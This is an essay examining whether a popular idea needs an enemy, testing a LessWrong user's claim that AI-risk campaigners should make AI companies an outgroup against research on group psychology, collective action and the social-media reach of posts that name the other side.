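# Does a Popular Cause Need an Enemy? The Evidence from Psychology and Public Campaigns

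## What does it mean to say that a popular idea needs an enemy?

Many political and social movements define themselves partly by the people they stand against. Trade unionists organise against employers, and anti-colonial nationalists organised against foreign rulers. Some writers and campaigners go further and claim that an idea needs an enemy to become widely popular, meaning an identifiable group for its supporters to oppose. If they are right, anyone who wants an unfamiliar idea to catch on has to find such a group. Social psychologists would call it an outgroup, their term for any group that people see as "them" and not "us", whether or not they dislike it.

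A recent version of this claim concerns artificial intelligence. On LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI, a user called acylhalide described a disagreement with an acquaintance. Both thought that hostile social media channels and protests make life harder for researchers and policy specialists who try to work with AI companies and the US government. They disagreed about which approach was more likely to succeed, because they disagreed about whether a social media campaign needs hostility. The acquaintance thought social media could raise awareness of AI risk without hostility to the companies and without naming their leaders. acylhalide thought hostility was almost a precondition for doing well on social media, because "The most popular ideas in society all have outgroups that are the enemy." Since campaigners want AI risk to become one of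 those ideas, acylhalide concluded that AI companies, and the governments that support them, must become an outgroup for large parts of society.

The post probably dates from mid-December 2025 or soon after, because the identifier in one of its links, read as a computer timestamp, gives 15 December 2025. That link, under the words "Here is empirical evidence", leads to a ChatGPT conversation and is the only evidence acylhalide offers. A chatbot's answer can point readers towards evidence, but a claim about all the most popular ideas needs something more like a survey, with a rule for which ideas count and a record of the ones that failed.

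acylhalide seems to have given some ground afterwards. In what looks like an answer to a commenter who had offered counterexamples, the same user agreed with them, objected that none of those problems required anybody to acquire power, and added: "Acquiring political power requires outgroups often." That is a different claim from the first one. "All" has become "often", and popularity has become political power.

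### Older versions of the claim

The best-known early version of this idea comes from Eric Hoffer, a self-taught American dock worker, who wrote in *The True Believer* (1951) that mass movements can rise and spread without a God but "never without belief in a devil". The quotation site WIST (2011) places the line in section 65 of the book. People tend to quote it as if it were a law of nature.

Hoffer, though, was writing only about religious movements, revolutions and nationalist movements in their most active phase, when followers are ready to die for the cause. Madigan's *The True Believer Revisited* (2001) traces the book to Hoffer's years of watching fascism, Nazism and communism rise in response to the Great Depression. Hoffer distinguished such movements from practical organisations, which appeal mainly to self-interest, and he warned in his preface that his explanations were "suggestions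 and arguments" even where they sounded categorical. A campaign for a safety law asks much less of its supporters than a revolution does, and Hoffer may not have meant his line to cover it.

Other passages in the book fit badly with the slogan. Hoffer thought that people who want to transform a nation must kindle an extravagant hope, and he predicted that if the Communists won Europe, it would be by preaching hope rather than by infecting people with hatred. He also thought that unity can produce hatred as well as result from it, because people who band together tightly, even to promote tolerance and peace, tend to become intolerant of those who disagree. If he was right, a movement may acquire its devil after it has formed. He also wrote that hatred is convenient for mobilising a community in its own defence, but that it makes the community lose many of the values it set out to defend.

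When Hoffer supports the use of an enemy, he is mostly describing people who already believe. His example is Martin Luther, who said that when his heart was too cold to pray, he warmed it by thinking about the wickedness of the Pope and other enemies. Hoffer doubted that propaganda of any kind could convert unwilling people. He thought it expressed opinions that people already held.

Saul Alinsky, a community organiser from Chicago, gave the tactical version of the claim in *Rules for Radicals* (1971). His thirteenth rule, in the text that The Spunk Archive reproduces online, is "Pick the target, freeze it, personalize it, and polarize it." He explained that an organiser in a complex society has to single out the opposition and hold it in place. Under rule 12, in the list that the Texas Politics Project at the University of Texas reprints, a successful attack requires a constructive alternative,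 because the opponent may suddenly agree and ask the organiser what to do next. So Alinsky had in mind a dispute with a specific demand and an opponent who could grant it. He was telling organisers how to win such disputes, which most of the city may never hear about, rather than explaining how ideas become popular with the public.

acylhalide also sends readers to an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, and here the reference does not do the job. Alexander (2017), in *I Can Tolerate Anything Except The Outgroup*, which he first published on his own blog in September 2014, wanted to explain why many educated American liberals praise groups they do not belong to and denounce "white people" or "America", groups to which they do belong. He began by splitting the word "outgroup" in two. In the weak sense it covers any group that a person is not in. In the strong sense it means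 the people whom that person really cannot stand, and these, Alexander argued, come from "proximity plus small differences". The Nazis persecuted German Jews, who resembled them in most respects, and got along well with the Japanese, who did not.

On this account, the strong outgroup of American liberals is American conservatives. Alexander's most vivid evidence is anecdotal. He reports that acquaintances who had been disgusted to see anyone rejoice at Osama bin Laden's death later celebrated Margaret Thatcher's. He also cites an experiment by Iyengar and Westwood, who asked people to choose between candidates for a scholarship. Democrats chose the candidate from their own party about 80 percent of the time, and Republicans did so 69 percent of the time. When the candidates differed by race, white participants split only 56 to 44, and in the opposite direction from the one the researchers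 expected.

All of this is about how strongly people can feel about an outgroup, but Alexander never argues that a popular idea needs one. He ends by asking for more tolerance, from himself as well as others, and what he most dreads is that people will use the essay to attack liberals. A reader could still take from it the premise that hostility to an outgroup is a powerful motive, but the essay doesn't argue that every popular idea depends on that hostility.

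### Five kinds of enemy and four kinds of success

The word "enemy" covers several roles, and different people can fill them. Suppose a tannery discharges waste into a town's river and lobbies against any limit on the discharge. The tannery is an *opponent*, meaning a person or organisation that works against a cause's aim. The campaigners' leaflets blame the tannery's manager, so he is the *villain*, the person or organisation that a message blames for a harm. Only the county council can set a limit, so the council is the *target*, the person or body from which the campaign demands a change. The townspeople may also look down on the village where the tannery's workers live, which makes the villagers an *outgroup*, even though no leaflet mentions them and they may want a clean river too. The campaigners could instead blame no one and declare war on cholera, which is an *impersonal enemy*,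 meaning something people fight against that is not a group of people.

The distinctions between these roles hardly matter when one organisation fills every human role in a dispute, but they matter a great deal when somebody uses evidence about one role to draw a conclusion about another. It is fairly easy to show that a cause will have opponents. *In defence of conflict theory*, another essay from the LessWrong community, makes a case of that sort. It uses "mistake theorists" for people who treat political problems as errors that better analysis can fix, and "conflict theorists" for people who treat them as struggles between parties with different interests. It argues that mistake theorists can only get to work once conflict theorists have forced an issue on to the agenda, against opponents much more powerful than themselves. Its main example is democracy.

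If all of that is true, campaigners should expect resistance and prepare to beat it, but whether they should also stir up hostility is a separate question. The campaigners by the river can rebut the tannery's lobbyists and outvote them in the council without despising anybody. Psychologists who study online messages make a similar distinction between ingroup solidarity (expressed support for or pride in one's own group) and outgroup hostility (expressed anger, contempt or blame towards another group). acylhalide is asking for outgroup hostility. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* presents the opposing view in the wider dispute over how to campaign on AI, but accepts that dramatic stories of conflict between enemies attract attention.

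Attention is only one meaning of "popular". *Spread* is how far a message travels, which researchers usually measure by shares, likes and comments. *Agreement* is how many people say they hold the view or support the policy when asked. *Mobilisation* is getting supporters to give money, volunteer, protest or vote. *Policy* is what a government or company changes.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported figures that show how little the first of these, spread, reveals about the rest. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. These view counts don't show how many viewers came away worried, let alone how many would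 support a law. The comparison also suggests that reach depends heavily on whose audience a campaigner borrows, which is separate from whether the message has an enemy in it.

A campaign can achieve some of the four outcomes without the others. Alexander's essay gives the example of the comedian Russell Brand, who recorded a rant against Fox News for an online audience that, Alexander guesses, included almost no Fox viewers. His fans loved it, but there was hardly anyone watching for it to persuade. A proposal can also have the support of most of the public without anyone protesting for it, and a small, well-organised group can sometimes get a law passed that most voters have never thought about.

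acylhalide's argument moves between these outcomes without marking the steps. It begins with doing well on social media, which is spread. It goes on to the most popular ideas in society, which sounds like agreement, and by the time of the reply the subject is political power. Good evidence that hostility helps with the first would leave the other two open.

### The argument, step by step

With the terms in place, the argument looks like this:

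1. Every one of the most popular ideas in society has an outgroup.
2. AI risk ought to become one of the most popular ideas.
3. So AI risk must have an outgroup.
4. So AI companies and the governments that support them must become that outgroup.

The first premise could mean three things. An outgroup is *necessary* for popularity if no idea becomes popular without one, *sufficient* if every idea that has one becomes popular, and *helpful* if having one raises an idea's chances. People frequently switch between these meanings, as acylhalide does: "all" implies that an outgroup is necessary, "almost a necessary precondition" weakens that claim slightly, and "often" no longer implies it. Nobody seems to hold that an outgroup is sufficient, since plenty of fringe sects have enemies but few followers.

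If the premise holds without exception, for future ideas as well as past ones, then Step 3 follows only in the weak sense that AI risk will have an outgroup by the time it is popular. That doesn't mean anybody has to create one. Every best-selling novelist has hostile reviewers, but they arrive with the sales, so an unknown novelist cannot become a best-seller by commissioning bad reviews. To turn the regularity into advice, acylhalide needs a further premise, that the outgroup comes first and helps make the idea popular. Hoffer's remark that unity breeds hatred is one reason to doubt that this always happens.

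The premise is also about the *most* popular ideas, and AI risk may not need to be one of them. The few at the very top, the great religions and nations, may all have enemies. Food hygiene has never inspired that kind of devotion, yet governments enforce it and most people comply. A campaigner who wants a law needs enough support to pass it, which may be far less than a great religion or nation has.

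"Must" in step 4 means that campaigners should do this, which also depends on what they would give up. According to acylhalide, both parties to the original disagreement accepted that hostility makes cooperation with companies and governments harder. Even if an outgroup were useful, campaigners would have to weigh that benefit against the value of the work it disrupts, and the post contains only a guess about which plan is likelier to succeed.

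### Counting the ideas that failed

Even a long, accurate list of popular ideas and their enemies can fail to show whether enemies help, though such a list is the natural way to support the first premise. In a hypothetical set of 200 ideas, of which 20 became popular, the list would name the enemies of those 20 but would not show whether the other 180 had enemies too.

| | Has an outgroup | Has no outgroup |
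|---|---|---|
| Became popular | 18 | 2 |
| Stayed obscure | 162 | 18 |
| Share that became popular | 10% | 10% |

In this imaginary world, having an outgroup makes no difference to whether an idea becomes popular. Outgroups are equally common among popular ideas (18 out of 20) and obscure ones (162 out of 180), at 90 per cent in both cases. An idea has a one in ten chance of becoming popular whether or not it has an outgroup. Somebody who looks only at the top row can't see this, because it covers only the popular ideas.

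The comparison changes if the top row stays the same and only the failures differ. If 72 obscure ideas had an outgroup and 108 did not, then 18 of the 90 ideas with an outgroup succeeded (20%), against 2 of the 110 without one (just under 2%), so ideas with an outgroup were eleven times as likely to succeed. If instead 172 obscure ideas had an outgroup and only 8 did not, the figures are 18 of 190 (about 9.5%) against 2 of 10 (20%), and ideas with an outgroup did worse. All three cases have the same popular ideas and differ only in the obscure ones, which are hard to collect because they have been forgotten.

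The claim that a popular idea needs an enemy is much easier to test than the claim that an enemy helps, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute it. The two popular ideas without an outgroup refute it in every version of the table, including the one where an outgroup improves the odds elevenfold. The most likely place to find a counterexample is among what sociologists call consensus movements, organised efforts for change that have wide support and little or no organised opposition. Finding one would not show whether an enemy usually helps.

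Even a complete table would not show whether having an enemy makes an idea popular. An idea that threatens a rich industry is likely to make enemies, and it may also be likely to draw attention because so much money is at stake. Enemies and popularity would then occur together without either causing the other. Popularity might also come first and provoke the opposition. Researchers can learn something by checking which came first, and more by running experiments that compare versions of a message with and without an enemy.

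### Enemies found afterwards

The claim that a popular idea needs an enemy stops meaning anything if almost anyone can count as the enemy. Almost every change inconveniences somebody. Even toothbrushing could be said to have enemies, such as the makers of sweets, or the people who do not brush and whom everyone else finds faintly disgusting. With enough hindsight, every example in the right-hand column of the table could be reclassified in this way, and no counterexample could refute the claim. But if successful and obscure ideas all have an outgroup, having one cannot explain why some succeed. The claim would also give a campaigner nothing to do, because AI risk would already have its outgroup.

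We should decide what counts as an outgroup before looking at a case. An idea has an outgroup if its supporters saw some set of people as "them" while the idea was still growing, and the evidence should come from what they wrote and did at the time. An opponent whom a historian identifies later does not count, nor does one whom supporters treated as a colleague with a mistaken view. We should also define "popular" in advance, or a defender of the claim can always reply that the counterexample was never popular enough.

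A second way to defend the claim is to widen "enemy" to include diseases, poverty or ignorance. Hoffer's "devil" can be read this way. The wider claim is more plausible, since it is hard to campaign for anything without being against something. But it no longer supports acylhalide's conclusion. If an impersonal enemy is enough, campaigners can oppose a dangerous AI system and leave the companies out of it.

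### Which outgroup?

Even if ideas without a human outgroup do stay obscure, as acylhalide claims, the premises give no reason to choose AI companies and the governments behind them as the enemy. Campaigners could instead choose investors, a rival country's laboratories, or enthusiasts who want AI built as fast as possible. To reach step 4, acylhalide would have to show that these alternatives work less well or do more damage.

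Alinsky and Alexander would choose different enemies. Alinsky's organiser needs somebody who can grant a demand, such as a minister or a chief executive. Alexander's account suggests people who live close to the audience and differ from it slightly. For most American voters, that means the other political party far more than a technology firm in San Francisco. A campaign against that party would have an enemy its audience already dislikes, but it would give up on about half the electorate. AI companies may look like the obvious outgroup mainly to someone in acylhalide's position. Some people on LessWrong support safety researchers who work inside those companies, as the post notes, so the companies are closer to LessWrong users than to the general public.

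Governments are an even stranger choice of enemy, because acylhalide also wants to elect politicians who favour a pause in AI research, and a government would have to enforce that pause. The campaign would be teaching people to see the state as "them" while relying on the state to carry out its main demand. A campaigner could perhaps oppose only the officials now in office and not the institution they run, but that outgroup is much smaller than the one in the post.

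## Do people need a common enemy to act as a group?

The claim that a popular idea needs an enemy owes much of its appeal to an older belief that people unite when they have someone to oppose. In *The Psychology of Prejudice*, the social psychologist Marilynn Brewer (1999) traces this belief to the sociologist William Graham Sumner. Sumner argued in 1906 that scarcity forces people to band together and compete with other groups, so loyalty within the group and hatred of outsiders grow from the same cause. If Sumner was right, a campaign that builds loyalty among its supporters will also build hatred of outsiders.

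### Groups with an outgroup and no enemy

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, tried to find out how little it takes to make people favour their own group. He and three colleagues described the first experiments in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971). According to *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, the researchers asked boys of 14 and 15 to guess how many dots were on a screen or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They told each boy privately that his answers had put him in a particular group, though they had assigned him at random. Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and a group. He never met his group or gave money to himself.

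In the 1971 experiments, the wish to get their own group as far ahead as possible had the clearest effect on the boys' choices, even when it cost their group money. Suppose a boy has to choose between three pairs of payments. The first gives 7 points to a member of his own group and 1 to a member of the other group, the second gives 13 to each, and the third gives 19 to his own side and 25 to the other. The third option gives the most to his own group and the most in total. A boy who picks the first gives up 12 points for his own side to put it 6 points ahead.

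Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, add that fairness also influenced the choices, and that people still favoured their own group when the researchers told them the group assignment was random. Critics suspected that participants were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis when questioned afterwards, and that this minority did not always act on it. They also argued that if a hint from an experimenter is enough to set off competition, it still needs explaining why competition is so much easier to set off than cooperation.

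The basic result has held up well. Rahal and Spuntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, looked well beyond the usual Western students and, according to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, found favouritism in every country, though its strength varied. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues also summarise a 2017 review by Pechar and Kranton of four decades of experiments. It found that favouritism grows when members share a common fate or when researchers encourage them to see the outgroup as immoral, and shrinks when researchers emphasise equality.

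These experiments support one part of the case for an enemy, because they show that an outgroup can be created very easily. But the outgroup wasn't an enemy, since the boys had no quarrel with it and nothing to fear from it, and nobody asked them to do anything together. It isn't clear that they wanted to hurt anyone, either. Brewer cites experiments in which the bias almost vanished when people divided up costs instead of rewards, which suggests that people will favour their own group but hesitate to harm the other. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe the later evidence as inconsistent, with a few studies confirming the difference and others finding none.

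### When loyalty and hostility go together

Brewer's own evidence comes from a 1976 book in which she and Donald Campbell reported how 30 ethnic groups in East Africa saw themselves and one another. Almost all rated themselves above every other group on qualities such as honesty and friendliness. But there was essentially no correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders. If Sumner was right, the groups with the highest opinion of themselves should have kept the most distance. One informant told the researchers, "we have our ways and they have their ways."

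Brewer explains this by the purpose groups serve. People depend on each other's help but can't help everyone, so they trust members of their own group, whom they can expect to return that trust. Some people must therefore be outside the group, but nobody has to dislike them. An idea's supporters could have an outgroup in this sense if they had a name and a meeting place, since everyone else would be "them".

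Brewer accepts that loyalty and hostility become linked when people believe that an outgroup threatens their group's interests or survival. She cites Duckitt and Mphuthing, who found that Black South Africans who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes towards Afrikaners, but not towards English-speaking whites. She adds that political leaders can deliberately exploit group boundaries, since fear of outsiders makes followers more cohesive. This fits acylhalide's later claim, that acquiring political power often requires outgroups, much better than the original claim about all popular ideas.

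Brewer also thinks that people want both to belong and to be distinctive, so relatively small groups command the strongest loyalty. If she is right, a popular cause will find it hard to bind its supporters tightly, because a cause that most of the country supports gives nobody a distinctive group to belong to. Either an outgroup or a local branch might help to restore that distinctiveness.

### The case for an enemy

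People in Tajfel's experiments give up little by favouring their group, whereas campaigns ask people to give up time and money, often for a benefit they would enjoy anyway if others did the work. Economists study this problem with a game called the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by keeping their money but the group does better if everyone contributes.

Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef (1994) studied this dilemma within a conflict between groups. *Experimentvorstellung*, a set of German-language seminar slides by Dengler and Mahl, describes the design. The participants were 90 male students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who could not talk to each other. In the conflict game, two teams of three played against each other. Each player had five shekels, which he could keep or pay in. Each payment added three shekels to the bonus of everyone on his own team, including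 himself, and took three from the bonus of everyone on the other team. A player who paid in therefore lost two shekels, while his two teammates gained three each. If all six paid in, the bonuses cancelled out and each player was five shekels worse off.

A comparison game kept the dilemma within the team but took away the conflict with another team. People contributed about twice as much for their team when there was another team to beat. The average contribution was 5.47 in the conflict game, against 3.07 and 2.37 in two versions of the comparison game with lower and higher payoffs. Neither pure selfishness nor concern only for the team would predict this difference, because a selfish player should keep the money in either game and a player who cares only about the team should always pay in.

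This is probably the best experimental evidence that an opponent helps a group to act. Bornstein and Erev (1994), in *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance*, report a similar effect in a real-life setting. The first of two reasons for caution is that the effect may not last, and campaigns for a law usually need supporters who will keep going for years. Bornstein, Winter and Goren, in *Experimental study of repeated team-games*, had people play both games for 40 rounds. The conflict game again produced more cooperation at first, but contributions fell over time and the difference disappeared.

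The second is a failed replication. In *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*, Weisel and Zultan ran the games with 444 people in Jena, Germany. In the original game, each group could both harm the other and be harmed by it, and they also tested these separately. In one new condition, a group could lose money because of the other group's contributions but could not do damage in return. In another, it could do damage but was safe itself. They also described the payoffs in two ways, as a comparison between the groups, as Bornstein and Ben-Yossef had, or as the harm that each contribution did to individual people.

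| Situation of the player's group | Contributed, when described as a comparison of groups | Contributed, when described as harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Can harm and be harmed | 41.7% | 22.2% |
| Can be harmed only | 60.4% | 26.3% |
| Can harm only | 37.5% | 43.9% |

In the first column, which follows the 1994 presentation, ordinary conflict raised contributions only slightly, from 38.3% to 41.7%. Only people who scored high on a measure of concern for others contributed significantly more in the conflict. Contributions rose most in groups that were under threat but could not hurt anyone. Groups that could hurt the other side without being under threat themselves contributed no more than groups with no conflict. So people seem to have cooperated more because their group was threatened, not because they could strike at an enemy.

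However, the second column shows that the same threat *reduced* contributions when the instructions described it as harm to individuals. Weisel and Zultan conclude that people look after whichever they feel is threatened, themselves or their group. They had not predicted the effect of personal threat, and each condition had only about 50 or 60 people, so that result needs to be replicated. If it holds, whether a threat mobilises people depends partly on whether they see it as aimed at their group or at them personally.

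### Helping the group without hurting the other side

In Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's conflict game, each contribution both helps the player's own team and hurts the other, so we can't tell from it which of these the player wanted. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv designed a game that separates the two motives (*“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation*, 2008).

In a version with three players on each side, everyone starts with ten tokens and decides privately what to do with each of them:

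- A token that the player keeps is worth two shekels to that player.
- A token in the *harmless pool* pays one shekel to each of the three members of the player's own group, including the player.
- A token in the *harmful pool* does the same, and also takes one shekel from each of the three members of the other group.

Contributing a token to either pool therefore costs the player one shekel (two given up, one back) and earns the group three. The pools differ only in their effect on the other group. A player who wants to help their own group has no reason to choose the harmful pool unless they also want the other group to lose money or want to finish further ahead of it.

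In one possible round, Ann, Ben and Cara face three opponents who keep all their tokens. Ann puts her ten tokens in the harmless pool, Ben keeps his, and Cara puts hers in the harmful pool. The 20 contributed tokens pay each member of their group 20 shekels. Ann and Cara finish with 20 each, and Ben finishes with 40 because the tokens he kept are worth another 20. Each opponent's tokens are also worth 20 shekels, but Cara's choice takes away 10, leaving them with 10 each. If Cara had chosen the harmless pool, her own group would have received the same amount and each opponent would have finished with 20.

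If all six players put everything in the harmless pool, each earns 30 shekels. If all six use the harmful pool, each gains 30 shekels from their own group's tokens (including their own ten) but loses 30 to the other group's, and so earns nothing from the round. The experimenters can add a fixed sum beforehand so that nobody ends up in debt.

In the 2008 experiment, people who contributed gave almost entirely to the harmless pool. The researchers also let some groups talk among themselves before playing, which raised contributions to the group but not to the harmful pool.

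Groups of strangers in a laboratory strongly preferred the harmless pool even after a conflict that may have given them a reason to hate each other. In *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” in Repeated Interaction Between Groups*, Halevy, Weisel and Bornstein (2012) put half the groups through a period of heightened conflict and the other half through peaceful coexistence before the groups played the game repeatedly. Contributions to both pools fell somewhat over time as players grew more selfish, but those to the harmless pool stayed well ahead throughout.

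For *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) recruited football fans and supporters of political parties, because a few rounds of a money game may be a poor substitute for a real rivalry. Participants were again generally reluctant to harm the other side, except when the groups differed over morality. In a friendlier version of the game, players could help only their own group or, at the same cost, help both. Greater enmity made people more likely to leave the other group out, but not more likely to take money from it.

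That exception matters because many campaigns say their opponents are morally wrong, which football clubs don't usually say about their rivals. This was the situation in which Weisel and Böhm's participants were willing to do harm, so campaigners who want hostility may be able to produce it. But the experiments give little reason to think that campaigners need it, since people readily helped their own group when doing so harmed no one.

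Weisel and Zultan object that all the experiments with the harmless pool described the payoffs in terms of individuals, a description that removed the mobilising effect of conflict in their own study. Players may have avoided the harmful pool because the instructions made them think about the people who would lose money. Describing the payoffs in terms of rival groups might have brought out more aggression.

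The games also have a more basic limit, because a second group was always present. They test whether people need hostility to contribute, but not whether they need an outgroup. Even in Weisel and Zultan's condition without conflict, the instructions mentioned a Group A and a Group B, to keep the wording the same across conditions. A proper test would compare these groups with one whose members had never heard of another group. The mere presence of the other group may have made players think of themselves as a team, as it did for Tajfel's boys.

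### Robbers Cave and the shared problem

If an outgroup helps people feel like a team, a shared problem might have the same effect. The best-known evidence for this comes from Muzafer Sherif, a Turkish-American social psychologist. In the summer of 1954, he and his colleagues took 22 boys aged about 11 to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They kept the boys in two separate groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, until each group had settled in. Then they held a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The groups insulted each other, burned flags and raided each other's cabins.

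Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not calm them down, so the staff arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failure of the water supply and a truck that would not start. These problems were what the previous section called an impersonal enemy. After several of them, the hostility faded and some boys made friends in the other group. Sherif used the term "superordinate goals" for goals that both groups want and neither can reach without the other.

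Even here the boys had a possible human enemy, because the staff had suggested that vandals might be to blame for the trouble with the water. At an earlier camp, in 1949, Sherif had tried a common enemy more directly by entering the boys as one team in a softball match against outsiders. The match brought them together for a time, but he thought it a poor remedy because it moved the conflict to larger groups.

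Later critics have questioned how much the boys' behaviour shows about groups in general. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist and writer Gina Perry went back to Sherif's records and described staff who worked to stir up the conflict they were supposed to be observing. She also described a 1953 camp in New York State that Sherif abandoned. The boys there had become friends before the staff divided them, and they grew suspicious of the adults instead of turning on each other as planned. This counts against the idea that any two groups will fight if someone arranges a contest. It also suggests that the peace at Robbers Cave may have depended on how carefully the staff managed it.

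Brewer doubts that superordinate goals work as generally as Sherif hoped. A common problem may unite a loose group whose members already have some trust in each other, but two sharply separate groups that must rely on each other may instead notice how little trust they share. If they already dislike each other, she argues, a common threat can lead them to look for a scapegoat. So campaigners who use an impersonal enemy may still find that supporters from rival political parties blame each other for the problem.

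### Why people join collective action

Research on collective action examines how people decide whether to join a protest, a decision that none of the boys or students in these experiments faced. In a meta-analysis titled *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears (2008) statistically combined the results of earlier studies. They concluded that people are more likely to act for a group when they identify with it, when they think it has suffered an injustice, and when they believe that acting together will work.

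Group identity, perceived injustice and the belief that action works were about equally related to collective action, with average correlations of about 0.38, 0.35 and 0.34. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation between people that the factor accounts for, which is roughly 12 to 14 per cent. These shares overlap, because people who identify with a group also tend to notice when others mistreat it. In the model, identity leads to action partly through the other two factors.

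In *Toward a Comprehensive and Potentially Cross-Cultural Model of Why People Engage in Collective Action*, Maximilian Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) updated the analysis with data from more than 120,000 people. They found that the original motives still predicted action, and added moral conviction to the list. Much of this evidence is correlational, and many studies asked what people intended to do rather than what they did. Going on a march may also lead people to identify with the marchers and feel angrier on their behalf, so the correlations probably exaggerate how much a campaigner could achieve by strengthening any one motive.

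The model does not include hostility to an outgroup as a separate motive. Someone who thinks a cause needs an enemy could answer that perceived injustice already includes this hostility, since an injustice is something that somebody does to somebody else. The sociologist William Gamson made the fullest version of this argument in *Talking Politics* (1992). He argued that people need a shared understanding with three parts before they act together: *injustice*, which is moral indignation at a harm; *agency*, the belief that they can change things; and *identity*, a sense of "we", usually in contrast to a "they" with different interests or values.

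Gamson argued that indignation depends on seeing human beings behind the harm. People who blame bad luck or abstract forces tend to put up with their situation, and hunger or disease without a "they" is too vague a target for action. But he required less of an enemy than acylhalide does. Those responsible can be a company or a government agency, and they need only be selfish or indifferent, not malicious. He also warned that people looking for someone to blame may pick the wrong culprit and leave the real causes alone.

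Gamson based the book on conversations about subjects such as nuclear power and affirmative action among 37 small groups of working people in the Boston area. These conversations can show whether people talk about culprits when they are indignant, but not that people without a culprit fail to act, because Gamson didn't compare movements with and without a "they".

The meta-analyses can't settle whether people need a common enemy either. Researchers usually measured perceived injustice by asking whether a group was worse off than it deserved to be, or how angry people felt about its treatment. Many of the groups they studied were disadvantaged, such as women or ethnic minorities, so there was already a better-off group to compare them with. Perceived injustice was more strongly linked to action when studies measured anger or resentment than when they measured a less emotional judgement of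 unfairness. This gives Gamson some support, since people are usually angry at somebody.

Still, an injustice can exist without a villain. Suppose the poison in a town's river comes from a pipe that a long-dead factory owner laid in good faith. The county council has replaced such pipes in the rich districts but not this one. The people who live beside it can reasonably call that unfair and target the council, which could fix the pipe and hasn't. They have nobody to blame for laying it, and they may see the councillors as slow or short of money without hating them. If the poison were natural arsenic that affected everyone equally, and nobody yet knew how to remove it, the problem would be hard to call an injustice, and Gamson's worry about vague targets would apply.

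One experiment comes close to testing whether people will act as a group without a villain. For *The role of efficacy and moral outrage norms in creating the potential for international development activism*, Emma Thomas and Craig McGarty (2009) asked people to discuss in small groups how to fight poverty and preventable disease in developing countries. Discussion increased their commitment to act, especially when the researchers encouraged the groups to treat outrage as the proper response. The outrage also strengthened their identification with other supporters and their belief that action would work. Poverty and disease are among the abstractions that Gamson thought too vague to mobilise anyone, though some participants may have had a culprit in mind. The study also measured commitment soon after the discussion, not what participants did in the following months.

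## Do messages that attack an opponent spread further?

In the laboratory games, players had to give up tokens to hurt the other group, but people can repost an insult in a second or two without giving up anything. People who leave the harmful pool alone might still pass on a post that mocks their opponents, so we also need to look at what they share.

### Naming the other side in American politics

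The best-known study of this question, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021), covers 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by members of the US Congress and by news outlets with a political leaning, such as MSNBC and Fox News. Most of the posts date from 2016 to 2020. A program counted the words in each post that referred to liberals or conservatives, using lists of the best-known politicians, the members of Congress, and labels such as "leftist" or "right-wing". In a Fox News post, "Biden" counted as an outgroup word and "Republican" as an ingroup word.

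Each extra outgroup word went with 67% more shares on average, after allowing for factors such as the number of followers and whether a post had a link or picture. Rathje and colleagues call this a rise in the odds of a share, but it is easier to picture as a multiplier of 1.67, which statisticians call a rate ratio. If a senator's posts get 100 shares when they don't mention the other party, the ratio predicts 167 shares for a similar post with one outgroup word and about 279 for one with two, because the second word multiplies the 167. A campaigner whose posts usually get three shares could expect about five for a post with one outgroup word.

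| Kind of word | Difference in shares for each extra word |
|---|---|
| Outgroup | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| Ingroup | +5% (may be chance) |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

Earlier research on what goes viral mostly looked at emotion. In 2017, William Brady and colleagues reported that political tweets got more retweets if they contained moral-emotional words, such as "shameful", which express a moral judgement and a feeling at once. The extra retweets came especially from people on the author's own side. Rathje and colleagues also found this effect, and described the outgroup effect as about 6.7 times as strong. That figure compares a 67% increase in shares with a 10% increase, so for the senator the difference is between 167 shares and 110, not a 6.7-fold difference in total shares.

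Each outgroup word was associated with 99% more shares for members of Congress but only 41% more for news outlets, perhaps because politicians have more partisan followers. Mentions of Donald Trump, who was president for most of the period, don't explain the result. Labels such as "leftist" were associated with the largest increase, at 91% per word, followed by the names of famous politicians at 82%. The figure was 43% for names from the full list of members of Congress, many of whom few readers would recognise.

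Rathje and colleagues found no difference between left and right, but later researchers have found differences in both directions. Lee and Kim (2026) report in *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* that conservative audiences tended to reward hostile attacks on the other side's leaders, while liberal audiences did not and sometimes penalised them. But in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (2025), a study of tweets by members of Congress, the most retweeted abusive tweets were by Democrats about Republicans. Campaigners can't safely assume that only one side likes hostility.

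Rathje and colleagues also claim more in their title than they counted. Their word list can detect that a post mentions the other side, but not whether it attacks that side. One of the most popular liberal posts, with 82,886 shares, simply announced Trump's impeachment. The reactions are better evidence of animosity, since each outgroup word was associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook, but readers can also be angry about plain news.

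### Solidarity in a crisis

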